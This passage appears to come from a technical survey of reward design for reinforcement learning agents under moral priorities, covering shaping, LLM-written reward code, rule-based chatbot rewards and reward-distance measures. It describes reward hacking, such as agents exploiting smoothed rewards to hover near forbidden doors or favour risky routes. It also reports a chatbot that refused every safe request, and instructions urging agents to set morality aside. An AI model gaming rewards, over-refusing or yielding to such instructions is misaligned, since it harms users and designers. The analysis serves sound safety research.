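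The evidence that shaping speeds up learning is strongest in small problems. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, the studies that reported faster learning mostly used grids or simple systems, while most successful robot training has used simpler, direct rewards.

### What happens when the trip ends

Most robot tasks end, so γᵀΦ(s_T) does not disappear by itself. Suppose the courier finds a patient on the corridor floor. Stopping to call for help ends the trip with a reward of 2, and driving on to the laboratory ends it with a reward of 1. The potential is 4 in the corridor and 10 at the laboratory, and there is no discounting. If these potentials remain when the trip ends, stopping scores 2 + 4 = 6 and driving on scores 1 + 10 = 11, before subtracting the same starting potential from both. Driving on now scores higher than stopping to help, which reverses the moral order.

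Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state prevents this. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) covers rewards in tasks that end. Giving all endings the same non-zero potential is not enough if future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a final potential of 3 is discounted to 1.05 after a 10-step trip and 0.36 after a 20-step trip. This gives the shorter trip an advantage of 0.68, enough to reverse a close moral preference for the longer one.

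If the potential is zero at every ending, complete trajectories from the same start keep their order and the differences between their returns. Both may change for trajectories from different starts, because each return loses its own starting potential. Recordings that stop partway through can also change order, because each return includes the potential of the state where the recording stopped. A designer who checks ordering constraints against short clips should therefore use the original reward. If the learning algorithm treats a training time limit as the end of the task, the potential must also be zero when time runs out.

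### Building the potential from ranked requirements

Hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS) turns a ranked set of requirements into a potential. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues introduced it in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) and tested it on five simulated tasks. Their journal article, *HPRS* (2025), extends the tests to eight tasks. The designer sorts the requirements into three classes, from highest rank to lowest: safety requirements, which must always hold; one target to reach; and comfort requirements, which should hold as often as possible. Requirements in the same class are not ranked against each other.

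Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1 in every state. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. The others score

1 − (size of the violation) / (largest possible violation),

so they change gradually. The potential adds up all the scores, after multiplying each one by the scores of every requirement that ranks above it. With one requirement in each class, this gives

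Φ = S + S·T + S·T·C.

Suppose the courier must keep its distance from people (S), reach the laboratory (T) and drive smoothly (C). When it is far from the laboratory, with T = 0.2, raising its smoothness score from 0.3 to 1 adds only 0.14 to the potential. Near the laboratory, with T = 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.63. If the courier comes too close to a person, the potential drops to zero. With a fixed weighted sum, the same improvement in smoothness would add equally to the potential at any distance from the laboratory.

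The base reward is 1 in any state that meets the target and 0 elsewhere, and a safety violation ends the run. Berducci and colleagues prove that adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each step from s to s′ leaves the best policies unchanged when there is no discounting. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after action a in state s. Then Q(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equations for the shaped reward. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in that state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

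This guarantee applies to the base reward, which depends only on reaching the target. A courier that hits someone halfway and one that gives up halfway both score 0, and smooth driving earns nothing. Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged cannot add a preference for safety or comfort that the base reward lacks. A designer who wants the agent's best policy to reflect a moral priority has to put that priority in the base reward.

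HPRS probably does add preferences in practice, because it is used outside the conditions for exact cancellation. The proof does not require terminal states to have zero potential. If the final potential stays in the total, a collision ends with 0, a safe trip that stops halfway in full comfort ends with 2, and a safe, comfortable delivery ends with 4 (3 plus the base reward of 1). Those totals are in the right order, but they can favor a policy that takes unacceptable risks. A courier that delivers on 51% of its trips and hits someone on the other 49% averages 2.04, more than the 2 it would get by always stopping safely halfway.

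Discounting also adds preferences if the shaping term leaves it out. Berducci and colleagues trained at least four of the eight tasks with a discount factor of 0.99, but their published shaping term has no discount. The potentials therefore don't fully cancel, and about 1% of each state's potential remains in the reward. Over a whole run, the shaping terms add up to a weighted average of the potentials after the start, minus the starting potential. Keeping the potential at 3 instead of 2 after the start therefore gains one point, at least as much as the base reward gives for reaching a one-time target.

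The researchers compared HPRS with expert-written rewards and several automatic methods, including a weighted sum that halved the weight from each class to the next. They trained ten agents per task with each reward and ran each agent 50 times. The table gives the share of runs that met both the safety requirements and the target.

| Task | HPRS | Expert reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole with an obstacle | 87% | 78% | 78% |
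| Lunar lander with an obstacle | 91% | 72% | 91% |
| Two-legged walker | 96% | 99% | 43% |
| Two-legged walker on rough ground | 85% | 29% | 3% |
| Driving round a track | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Following another car | 99% | 97% | 81% |
| Four-legged robot | 90% | 96% | 7% |
| Humanoid robot | 74% | 99% | 0% |

HPRS is far more consistent than the weighted sum and needed no tuning of weights for each task. But it did much worse than the expert reward on the humanoid. Although safety is supposed to come first, HPRS also violated it in 9% of lunar lander runs and 10% of runs with the four-legged robot, compared with 2% and 4% for the expert rewards.

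Berducci and colleagues also trained agents without the comfort requirements. Including them raised the share of time the walker kept its body at a comfortable angle from 33% to 80%. But in the car-following task, the share of time spent at or beyond the minimum comfortable distance fell from 85% to 55%, as the car more often stayed within the maximum distance. Since the base reward ignores comfort, these changes must come from the added preferences, from choices among equally good policies, or from agents that had not finished learning.

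Berducci and colleagues acknowledge that HPRS relies on measurements that change gradually, and they tested it with no more than seven requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses HPRS only for the target and comfort, and treats safety as a constraint. This suits a moral rule better, because the rule then does not depend on a shaping term that is supposed to cancel out. *Tiered Reward* (2022) proposes environment-independent reward structures, and reports fast learning and a proof that they lead to Pareto-optimal behaviour. However, Pareto optimality does not determine which of two conflicting goals should take priority.

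### Spreading rewards over time

Some agents learn a model that predicts future states and rewards, then practise inside it. Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found in *DreamSmooth* that these models often leave out rare rewards. The usual squared error encourages this. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 4. A model that predicts it at step 5 is wrong by 1 on two steps, for a total error of 2, while a model that predicts no reward has a total error of 1. The same arithmetic applies to penalties. If a model cannot predict exactly when a collision will happen, it may learn to leave the penalty out, and the courier then practises in a world where collisions carry no penalty.

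DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before the model learns to predict it. For example, a reward of 9 can become 1 on each of nine steps. Predicting these rewards one step late gives a total error of 2, while predicting no reward gives 9, so the model now does better by predicting the reward. In tests with three training runs per task, smoothing improved performance at handling objects on a desk, turning a block in a robot hand and loading rocks into a truck.

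Spreading rewards over time made performance worse in Crafter, a survival game with many achievements, even though the model predicted more of the rewards. Lee, Abbeel and Lee suspected that spreading rewards backwards in time made the model predict rewards that never came. In their comparison, spreading rewards only forwards worked best, spreading them both ways came second, and spreading them only backwards worked worst.

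Spreading a reward over several steps should leave each trajectory's total unchanged, so that the order of the trajectories stays the same. Forward-only spreading is a form of potential-based shaping if the state records recent events. Its potential is the negative of the reward that the agent has earned but not yet received. Like any potential, this must be zero at the end, so the last step must deliver any remaining reward or penalty. The recursive filter in the paper delivers 70% of a reward at once and the rest later, so a courier that ends its trip by blocking an exit would avoid 30% of the penalty. The evenly weighted nine-step filter also distorts endings. It fills the missing steps by repeating the last reward, so a penalty on the final step counts 1.67 times and a penalty one step earlier counts only 0.67 times.

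Backward spreading can reward an agent for nearly breaking a rule. Suppose a courier can save time worth 9 by cutting through an isolation ward, but entering the ward carries a penalty of 12. The designer spreads the gain over nine steps but leaves the penalty on the step where the courier enters, so that it marks exactly where the rule is broken. The model learns to predict a reward of 1 on each of the four steps before the door. In the model's predictions, the courier can approach the door, turn back and approach again, collecting reward each time without incurring the penalty. Real trips of this kind earn nothing, but the model learns that only after training on enough of them.

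Spreading the gain and the penalty together prevents this, because each step near the door gets −⅓. It does not help with a duty, which has no penalty to spread. For example, if completing a rescue earns 9, the model may predict a reward for waiting where rescues usually finish. Forward-only spreading avoids both problems, because the courier receives no gain or penalty until it has entered the ward or completed the rescue.

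Averaging scores across options can also break the moral order. Suppose five parking cells score −0.5, −2.5, 6, 2 and 0, and the first two block an exit. Every clear cell scores above every blocked one. If the designer replaces each score with the average of that cell and its neighbours, repeating the end scores where a neighbour is missing, the second cell rises to 1 and the fifth gets 0.67. The second cell now ranks above the fifth, even though it blocks the exit, because its average includes the 6 from the clear cell beside it. Averaging the blocked and clear cells separately gives −1.17 and −1.83 for the blocked cells and 4.67, 2.67 and 0.67 for the clear ones. This restores the moral order but leaves a jump of 6.5 between the second and third cells.

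## Using language models to write or score the reward

A language model can write the reward function as code, which then runs without the model, or it can read each option and give it a score that serves as the reward. Code suits robots because a formula can use their positions and speeds. It is hard to write a formula for whether a reply is judgmental, so model scores are a better fit for written answers.

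### Writing reward code and testing it

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later systems follow. It gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with the original reward removed, and prompts it to write 16 reward functions in Python. It trains an agent on each draft and scores the agent with a fixed measure of task success. It then prompts GPT-4 to write 16 improved versions of the best draft, using a report on how each component of that reward changed during training, because the success score alone doesn't show which component failed. Each search runs for five rounds, and the program runs five separate searches, so a single task can take 400 training runs.

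The tests covered 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. On 83% of the tasks, the generated rewards did better than rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks.

A reward can do well in this search even if part of it is wrong. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object, and the reward includes a penalty for turning it too fast. If the speed exceeds the limit by x, the penalty is

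0.2 · e^(−5x).

This penalty is almost 0.2 just above the limit but only about 0.001 when the speed is one unit over, so a courier penalized this way for speeding near patients would do better far above the limit than slightly above it. But the designer can find the mistake by reading the code, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

Eureka revises only the best draft of each round, so it drops mediocre drafts that might have led to excellent ones. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every draft in a tree. When choosing which to revise, it favours drafts that scored well or led to high-scoring ones, but also tries neglected ones. Early on, when most scores are near zero, it also uses the language model's estimate of how likely a draft is to produce an expert agent. The model then revises the chosen draft by changing its components, changing their weights, borrowing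 from high-scoring drafts, reasoning from the series of revisions that led to it, or trying a deliberately different design.

The table compares three methods on seven robot tasks, each limited to 80 reward drafts from GPT-4o. A score of 0 means performance equal to that of an agent trained on the success measure alone, and 1 means performance equal to that of an agent trained on the human-written reward. Revolve is an earlier method that evolves a population of drafts.

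| Method | Average over all seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Revolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |

The second column is calculated from the published score for each task. On the cabinet task, the human-written reward scored 0.11 and the bare success measure 0.04. Because that difference is so small, RF-Agent's score of 0.79 counts as almost 11 times the human improvement. RF-Agent still leads without this task, but by much less. On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, Gao and colleagues allowed 512 drafts. They acknowledge that all these methods need a lot of compute because they train repeatedly.

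### Selecting drafts by a moral ordering

Eureka and RF-Agent both select reward functions by task score. If the courier is scored on task value, the search keeps the drafts that train it to take the fast route. GPT-4 might include a collision penalty in some drafts, but the search will discard them if the penalty lowers task value.

A designer can use the moral ordering as the success measure. Eureka needs this measure only to pick the best trained agent and never calculates its gradient, so the measure can be a list of criteria in strict priority order, such as fewest collisions, then fewest blocked exits, then highest task value. The reward code can be smooth while the measure used to select it stays exact, which follows Booth and colleagues' advice to define the reward twice. RF-Agent combines scores along its tree, so it would need a number for each draft, such as the draft's position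 in the ranking.

The search is weakest when harm is rare. If all 80 drafts produce couriers with 0.002 expected collisions per trip, and the program tests each courier on 500 trips, about 29 couriers will have no collisions by luck. The search then treats those 29 as perfectly safe and chooses among them by the lower-ranked rules.

*Balancing Act* (2024) describes a system that selects reward functions according to social priorities. The rewards guide a planner that divides limited resources among many people, and a user may ask to prioritize several groups at once. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and a separate component scores each candidate on each requested priority. A rule from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, then combines the scores to select one candidate. The selected rewards matched complex requests significantly better than those from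 the comparison methods. The designer can inspect and change the rule, but choosing it is a moral decision, as it was when Ecoffet and Lehman used voting to combine moral theories.

People can also select the rewards. The original version of Revolve used human feedback, and Eureka can revise a reward in response to written comments. Human feedback is useful for qualities that nobody has measured, but not for rare harms.

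### Scoring answers against written rules

*Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) uses a language model's judgement as the reward, and Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, applies the idea to moral and social norms. If the designer asks the model one broad question, such as whether an action is acceptable, nobody can inspect the moral ordering behind its answers.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divide the question of how good a response is into smaller questions. They wanted to train a chatbot at OpenAI to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer safe ones. A written policy states the ideal response to each kind of request. When the chatbot should refuse, the ideal is a short apology and a plain refusal. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with forbidden content ranks last.

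A grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that statements such as "the response contains a short apology" are true. These probabilities, together with the probability that the answer belongs to each rank, are the features φ. The total reward is

R = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_help comes from a separate model of how helpful people find the answer, and the weights w are still unknown.

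To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. When the prompt was one to refuse, the four were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. The policy determines their ranking, so nobody has to compare them by hand. A program then fits the weights to this ranking using a hinge loss with a margin of 1. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop because each type of response has only about 20 features. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

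Suppose the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer 3, a judgmental refusal 1 and a polite refusal 0.5. The penalty for being judgmental must be at least 1.5 to put the polite refusal 1 point ahead of the judgmental one. The penalty for forbidden content must then be at least 4.5 to put the judgmental refusal 1 point ahead of the forbidden answer. With these penalties, the polite refusal scores 0.5, the judgmental one −0.5 and the forbidden answer −1.5. As with the courier's exit and collision penalties, raising the lower penalty means raising the higher one too.

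The weights depend on the answers used to fit them. If the chatbot learns to give a forbidden answer that the helpfulness model scores 6, that answer's total is 1.5, which is higher than the polite refusal's. Mu and colleagues test the ranking on examples not used for fitting, but this cannot rule out higher-scoring violations that emerge during training.

In the main comparison, researchers who knew the policy well labelled the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

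| Reward | Answers free of forbidden content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Trained on human safety comparisons as well | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness plus written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Mu and colleagues compare the chatbots by F1 score, which averages the two percentages with equal weight. A designer who ranked avoiding forbidden content strictly first would instead choose the chatbot trained on human safety comparisons. The difference in forbidden content is larger on a public set of unsafe prompts, where it appeared in about 4% of answers from the chatbot trained with written rules and 0.2% of answers from the one trained on human safety comparisons.

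The human annotators had followed instructions, but their comparisons included too few examples that ranked a needless refusal low, so in a first attempt the chatbot refused every safe request in the test set. With written rules, the program can generate those examples deliberately.

Results also depend on the grader. The largest model judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests.

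### Rubrics written for each question

A fixed set of rules works for refusals but not for every question people ask a chatbot. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate checklist of weighted items for each prompt. Checking an answer against a known solution is then a special case, a checklist with one item of weight 1. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics also help when the correct answer is known, because they can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues have subject experts guide the rubrics.

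When a reward adds up weighted rubric items, several minor items can outweigh a morally more important one. Suppose a hospital assistant's rubric gives 5 points for protecting a patient's identity and 1 point for each of six items on clarity and completeness. A reply that reveals the patient's name but meets the other six items scores 6, while a reply that only protects the name scores 5. Privacy takes priority only if its weight exceeds the combined weight of all lower-priority items, which is 6 here. The same condition applies in Veer and colleagues' reward for ranked driving rules.

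### Moral rewards for language model agents

A moral reward can apply to what a language model does as an agent as well as to what it writes. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) trains a language model on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

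They write two moral theories as rewards. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. The sums are then 6, 2 and 4, so cooperating raises the reward by 2 whatever the other player does. The deontological reward is −3 for defecting against a player who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise, so it scores forgiving a defector the same as retaliating. An illegal move earns −6, which ranks a garbled reply below betrayal, but this ranking serves training and has no moral meaning.

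The trained model carried its moral behaviour over to similar games. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) object that the games were too alike to prove that it had learned a general principle. They used 680 written dilemmas instead, such as whether to help a dying parent end their life. A language model labelled the choices that utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would each favour. An and Du then trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for each theory. A choice that fits the theory earns 3, one that doesn't earns −1, and an unclear answer earns −3. The model also earns 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to a total of 2.

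On 50 unseen dilemmas, the alignment score for utilitarianism rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for deontology from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score of 0.586. These figures are somewhat inflated, because An and Du report the point in training that scored best on those same 50 dilemmas. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

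Inspired by this work, Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, asks whether such training survives instructions that urge an agent to set its morals aside. The agents again play the prisoner's dilemma, with one of two rewards:

R = game payoff + 0.5 · (moral reward for the move)

R = game payoff + 0.5 · (judge's score for the reasoning).

The judge, a language model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores reasoning from 0 to 4 by its consistency with deontology, its quality and whether it supports the chosen move, with a penalty for trying to game the score. Singh trained three models, with 27, 9 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with untrained versions and versions trained on game payoffs alone.

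The main test used short stories with four possible actions, each scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. The most thorough experiment tested the largest model on 205 stories and repeated the training five times. A quarter of the training games included instructions to abandon morality.

| Training of the largest model | Fault score in normal conditions | Average rise under pressure |
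|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random rewards from 0 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral reward for the move | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Judge's score for the reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The random rewards show that exposure to the hostile instructions alone was not enough to make the model resist them. Both moral rewards helped a lot, though instructions to play a named fictional character still worked fairly well.

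The advantage of judging the reasoning is less certain. In a smaller comparison on 30 stories, the two moral rewards were almost equal for the largest model. Rewarding the move did slightly better for the 9-billion-parameter model, and the differences for the 8-billion-parameter model were within the margin of error. Although moral training made the largest model behave better in stories, it lowered the model's accuracy on 200 simple questions about right and wrong from 78% to 66.5%.

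Nobody checked the judge against human moral judgements. Singh acknowledges that the model may have learned the judge's own preferences, or surface features such as naming an ethical theory. The fault scores for the stories also come from a single research group.

The result for the move reward is also puzzling, because the largest model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, and Singh counted a positive moral reward in only 10 of 3,040 rollouts. It is unclear what those ten rewards were for, since Tennant and colleagues' deontological rule gives only penalties. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still push training in a useful direction, but notes that showing this would require a control with rare, non-moral rewards.

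### Coarse scales, ties and limits on the score

Scoring answers in whole numbers from 0 to 4 erases many differences and exaggerates others. Answers that deserve 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3, while answers that deserve 2.4 and 2.6 end up a full point apart. Both errors affect training.

An and Du train with GRPO, generating four answers to each prompt and comparing their scores. If all four get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the judge gives 95% of answers a 3 and the rest a 4, all four tie about 81% of the time. Ties are also common when scores saturate, meaning that most answers reach the top of the scale and better ones cannot score higher. Both are cases of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues found slows training.

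A designer can reduce ties by using the grader's probabilities, as Mu and colleagues do. For example, a grader might assign one answer a 70% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the expected scores are 3.3 and 3.1, so the model can learn from the difference. But if both answers are equally acceptable, the tie was correct, and the model is trained on a difference that reflects only the grader's uncertainty.

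GRPO in its usual form also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. If three answers score 10 and the fourth breaks a rule, training discourages the fourth equally whether the penalty is 25 or 2,500. The large penalties that rare harms require therefore lose much of their effect. They can also shrink the differences between the other answers. If four answers score 10, 8, 5 and −2,490, the difference between 10 and 5 is less than 0.01 after the division, compared with more than 1 if the last answer had scored 0.

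An and Du's limit on keyword rewards is a simple example of a bounded transformation, which limits how far a score can go. Choices that fit the theory get a total score between 3 and 5, and choices that don't get between −1 and 1, so adding moral keywords can't make a wrong choice outscore a right one. Without the limit, a wrong choice with 14 keywords would score 3.2 and outscore a right choice with none. The limit is less effective at separating unclear answers from wrong choices, because an unclear answer with enough keywords ties with a wrong choice that has none.

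The same idea could protect the ranking in Mu and colleagues' reward. Suppose a designer passes the helpfulness score through a sigmoid, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and sets the penalty for forbidden content at 4 times its estimated probability. With other features equal, an answer then outscores any answer whose probability of forbidden content is more than 0.25 higher, however helpful the riskier answer seems. This holds even for answers that have not yet appeared in training, provided that the grader's probabilities are right. Answers with equal penalties keep their order by helpfulness.

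Limiting the score with a sigmoid squeezes high scores together, so helpfulness scores of 5 and 6 end up only about 0.004 apart and the model gains little reward by improving further. It also changes which risks are worth taking, because it changes the spacing between scores.

This second drawback is serious when the limit applies to harms. With a collision penalty of 10,000 and a risk of 0.002, the courier's fast route scored −10. If the designer limits the penalty to 100, the fast route scores 9.8 and beats the long route, although a collision still scores far below a safe trip. A designer should therefore limit what the agent can gain from helpfulness or speed, and keep the penalty for serious harm large enough to outweigh that gain at the risks the agent will face.

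## Checking the reward and the trained agent against the intended preferences

The same checks apply whether a designer solves for a reward, learns it from comparisons, or has a language model write it. Some checks need a trained agent, but most need only the reward and some options to score, so the designer can do them before training, when mistakes are easy to fix.

### Testing the stated constraints

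The designer first computes the return of every option named in an ordering constraint and confirms that the better option scores higher. A reward taken directly from a linear programme passes automatically, but it may fail after someone smooths it, shapes it or rewrites it as code.

This test has to use the agent's own discount factor. Suppose the courier receives its whole reward at the end of the trip: 5 for the long route, which takes 60 steps, and 4 for the second route, which takes 40 steps and blocks an exit. Without discounting, the long route correctly ranks higher. With a discount factor of 0.98, the long route is worth 5 × 0.98⁶⁰, or 1.49, at the start of the trip, and the second is worth 4 × 0.98⁴⁰, or 1.78, so the courier would learn to block the exit.

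All else being equal, more violations should always score worse than fewer, even for options that nobody has listed. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* fitted a score to pairs of episodes, each one complete run of a game. In one of its three dilemmas, no episode in the data contained more than one violation. The fitted score correctly ranked episodes without violations highest. But when the game score was 40, it gave −26.2 to an episode with one violation and −21.9 to an episode with three. An agent trained on that score would gain by continuing to break the rule after the first violation. A program can expose this error by scoring a few invented episodes with two or three violations.

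### Held-out comparisons and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

To find out whether a reward ranks other options correctly, the designer needs comparisons that played no part in making it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarise the result of such a test in one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People rank some trajectories or policies, a program ranks the same ones by expected return, and the coefficient is

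(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, Q the number in opposite orders, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only in the human ranking. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Since it depends only on the order, potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged whenever shaping preserves that order.

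In their example, a car scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks risky driving above parking, though most people would prefer parking. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

This score weights all pairs equally. A reward that swapped only the risky driver and the certain crash would also get 0.67, although that mistake would matter less because neither is a sensible choice. A designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

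Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task. A ranking of 12 trajectories stood in for an expert's preferences. When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Their reported workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 with the reward functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficient, and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot. The task's own measure of success determined both the ranking and the right answers, so the study shows that people can use a correct ranking. It did not test how they would do with a flawed one.

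A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. An expert had chosen the better landing in each of 15 pairs of video clips. After every change of weights, all participants saw the return of each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of test landings, compared with 20% for the other five.

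The difference is large, but the groups are tiny. The 20% success rate has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one of the five participants produced nearly all of that group's successes. Adjusting the weights was still laborious, since participants changed them 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

The same paper turns the coefficient into a training loss called Soft-TAC. Each comparison contributes tanh(α · gap), where the gap is the preferred option's return minus the other's and α sets how sharply tanh rises from −1 to 1. Because tanh is bounded, one mislabelled comparison cannot dominate training. But a serious and correctly labelled comparison can also lose its influence if the reward ranks the options badly wrong. With α = 1 and a gap of −3, the gradient that would correct the order is about 1% of its maximum, while under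 the Bradley-Terry loss it is about 95%. A designer who has trained a reward to maximise the coefficient on some comparisons needs new ones to check it.

The choice of test options matters as much as their number. If 300 randomly chosen comparisons contain no errors, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but only for comparisons drawn from the same source. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of trajectories, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, which uses a four-by-four grid, coefficients from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. Twelve would not be enough for a hospital, which has far more kinds of situations.

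Random held-out comparisons can also share a misleading cue with the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this problem using CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, and levels of that kind cannot expose the mistake. Similarly, if all the emergency exits in the courier's recordings are under green lamps, a learned reward may penalise stopping under green lamps. Holding out a whole building or moving the lamps in simulation can reveal this error, which recordings from the same corridors cannot.

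### Pairs on either side of a moral boundary

A smooth reward's ranking errors occur close to moral boundaries, where random comparisons rarely fall, so the designer has to construct comparisons there. For each rule, the designer should pair an option that barely satisfies the rule but does badly on everything ranked below it with one that barely breaks the rule but does well on the rest.

For the exit rule, the first courier stops 2 centimetres clear of the exit zone and arrives late, and the second stops 2 centimetres inside it and arrives early. If the second scores higher, the designer repeats the test, doubling the distance each time, until the first scores higher. That distance is the width of the strip where the reward is unreliable. The designer then decides whether to accept that width or move the line in the reward outwards by the same amount.

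A second set of pairs tests smoothness across options. Two stops on the same side of the line, a centimetre apart and otherwise alike, should receive nearly equal scores, because no moral rule requires a large difference between them.

For rules about risk, the boundary is a probability. Under the earlier reward, with a penalty of 10,000 per collision, the long route scores 4 and the fast route scores 10 − 10,000p, where p is the fast route's expected number of collisions per trip. The fast route therefore scores higher once p falls below 0.0006. The long route's expected number is 0.0001, so at the boundary the fast route is expected to cause five more collisions per 10,000 trips. The designer can ask the hospital whether doubling the task value of every trip justifies that increase, and if it says no, the penalty is too small.

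### Distances between reward functions

Sometimes the designer has a second reward to compare with the first, such as the exact version of a smoothed reward. The numerical difference between the two is a poor test of whether they rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward can produce a large difference without changing the ranking, and a tiny reward is almost equal to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

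Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, define a distance called EPIC that ignores such irrelevant differences. It first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are randomly drawn states and actions. Any potential added to the reward cancels out of this expression. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The distance is

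√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The sample of transitions strongly affects the distance, so a designer who cares about rare harms has to include many of them in the sample. Suppose the courier's task rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for a collision is 25, and one sampled transition in a million is a collision. Leaving the penalty out of the reward then produces a distance of only about 0.01. If one sampled transition in ten is a collision, the same omission produces a distance of about 0.66. Both figures ignore the adjustment for shaping.

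Gleave and colleagues prove a limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct:

loss ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the correct reward, and K is the largest ratio of how often either reward's optimal policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the sample. The limit can be too loose to use. With 20 states, 3 actions and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 1,200. For a discount factor of 0.9, a reward size of 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, the formula then gives a maximum loss of 192, although the loss cannot exceed 20 if all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Even so, the distance did predict how well trained policies performed in experiments.

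Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC for giving no guarantee when the agent's final policy is not optimal. Their STARC distances also account for how the environment works. They treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in shaping, scale, or how they divide an action's expected reward among its possible outcomes. These are exactly the changes that preserve the order of all policies in a given environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, so a small distance guarantees similar behaviour and a large one means that some loss is possible. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC did.

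The courier example shows the effect of ignoring how reward is divided among outcomes. At 0.2 expected collisions, a penalty of 25 per collision lowers the fast route's score by 5, and so does a fixed penalty of 5 for entering the corridor. In this hospital the two rewards rank all policies identically, and a STARC distance between them is zero. In a hospital where the corridor is ten times safer, the first reward lowers the fast route's score by 0.5 and the second still lowers it by 5, so the designer has to measure the distance again for each environment.

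Both distances ignore scale, so the designer has to compare complete rewards, including the task value, rather than only their moral parts. With an exit penalty of 4 and a collision penalty of 40, the long route scores 5, the second route 4 and the fast route 2. If both penalties are halved, the distance between the original and new moral parts is zero, but the routes now score 5, 6 and 6, and the courier no longer takes the long route.

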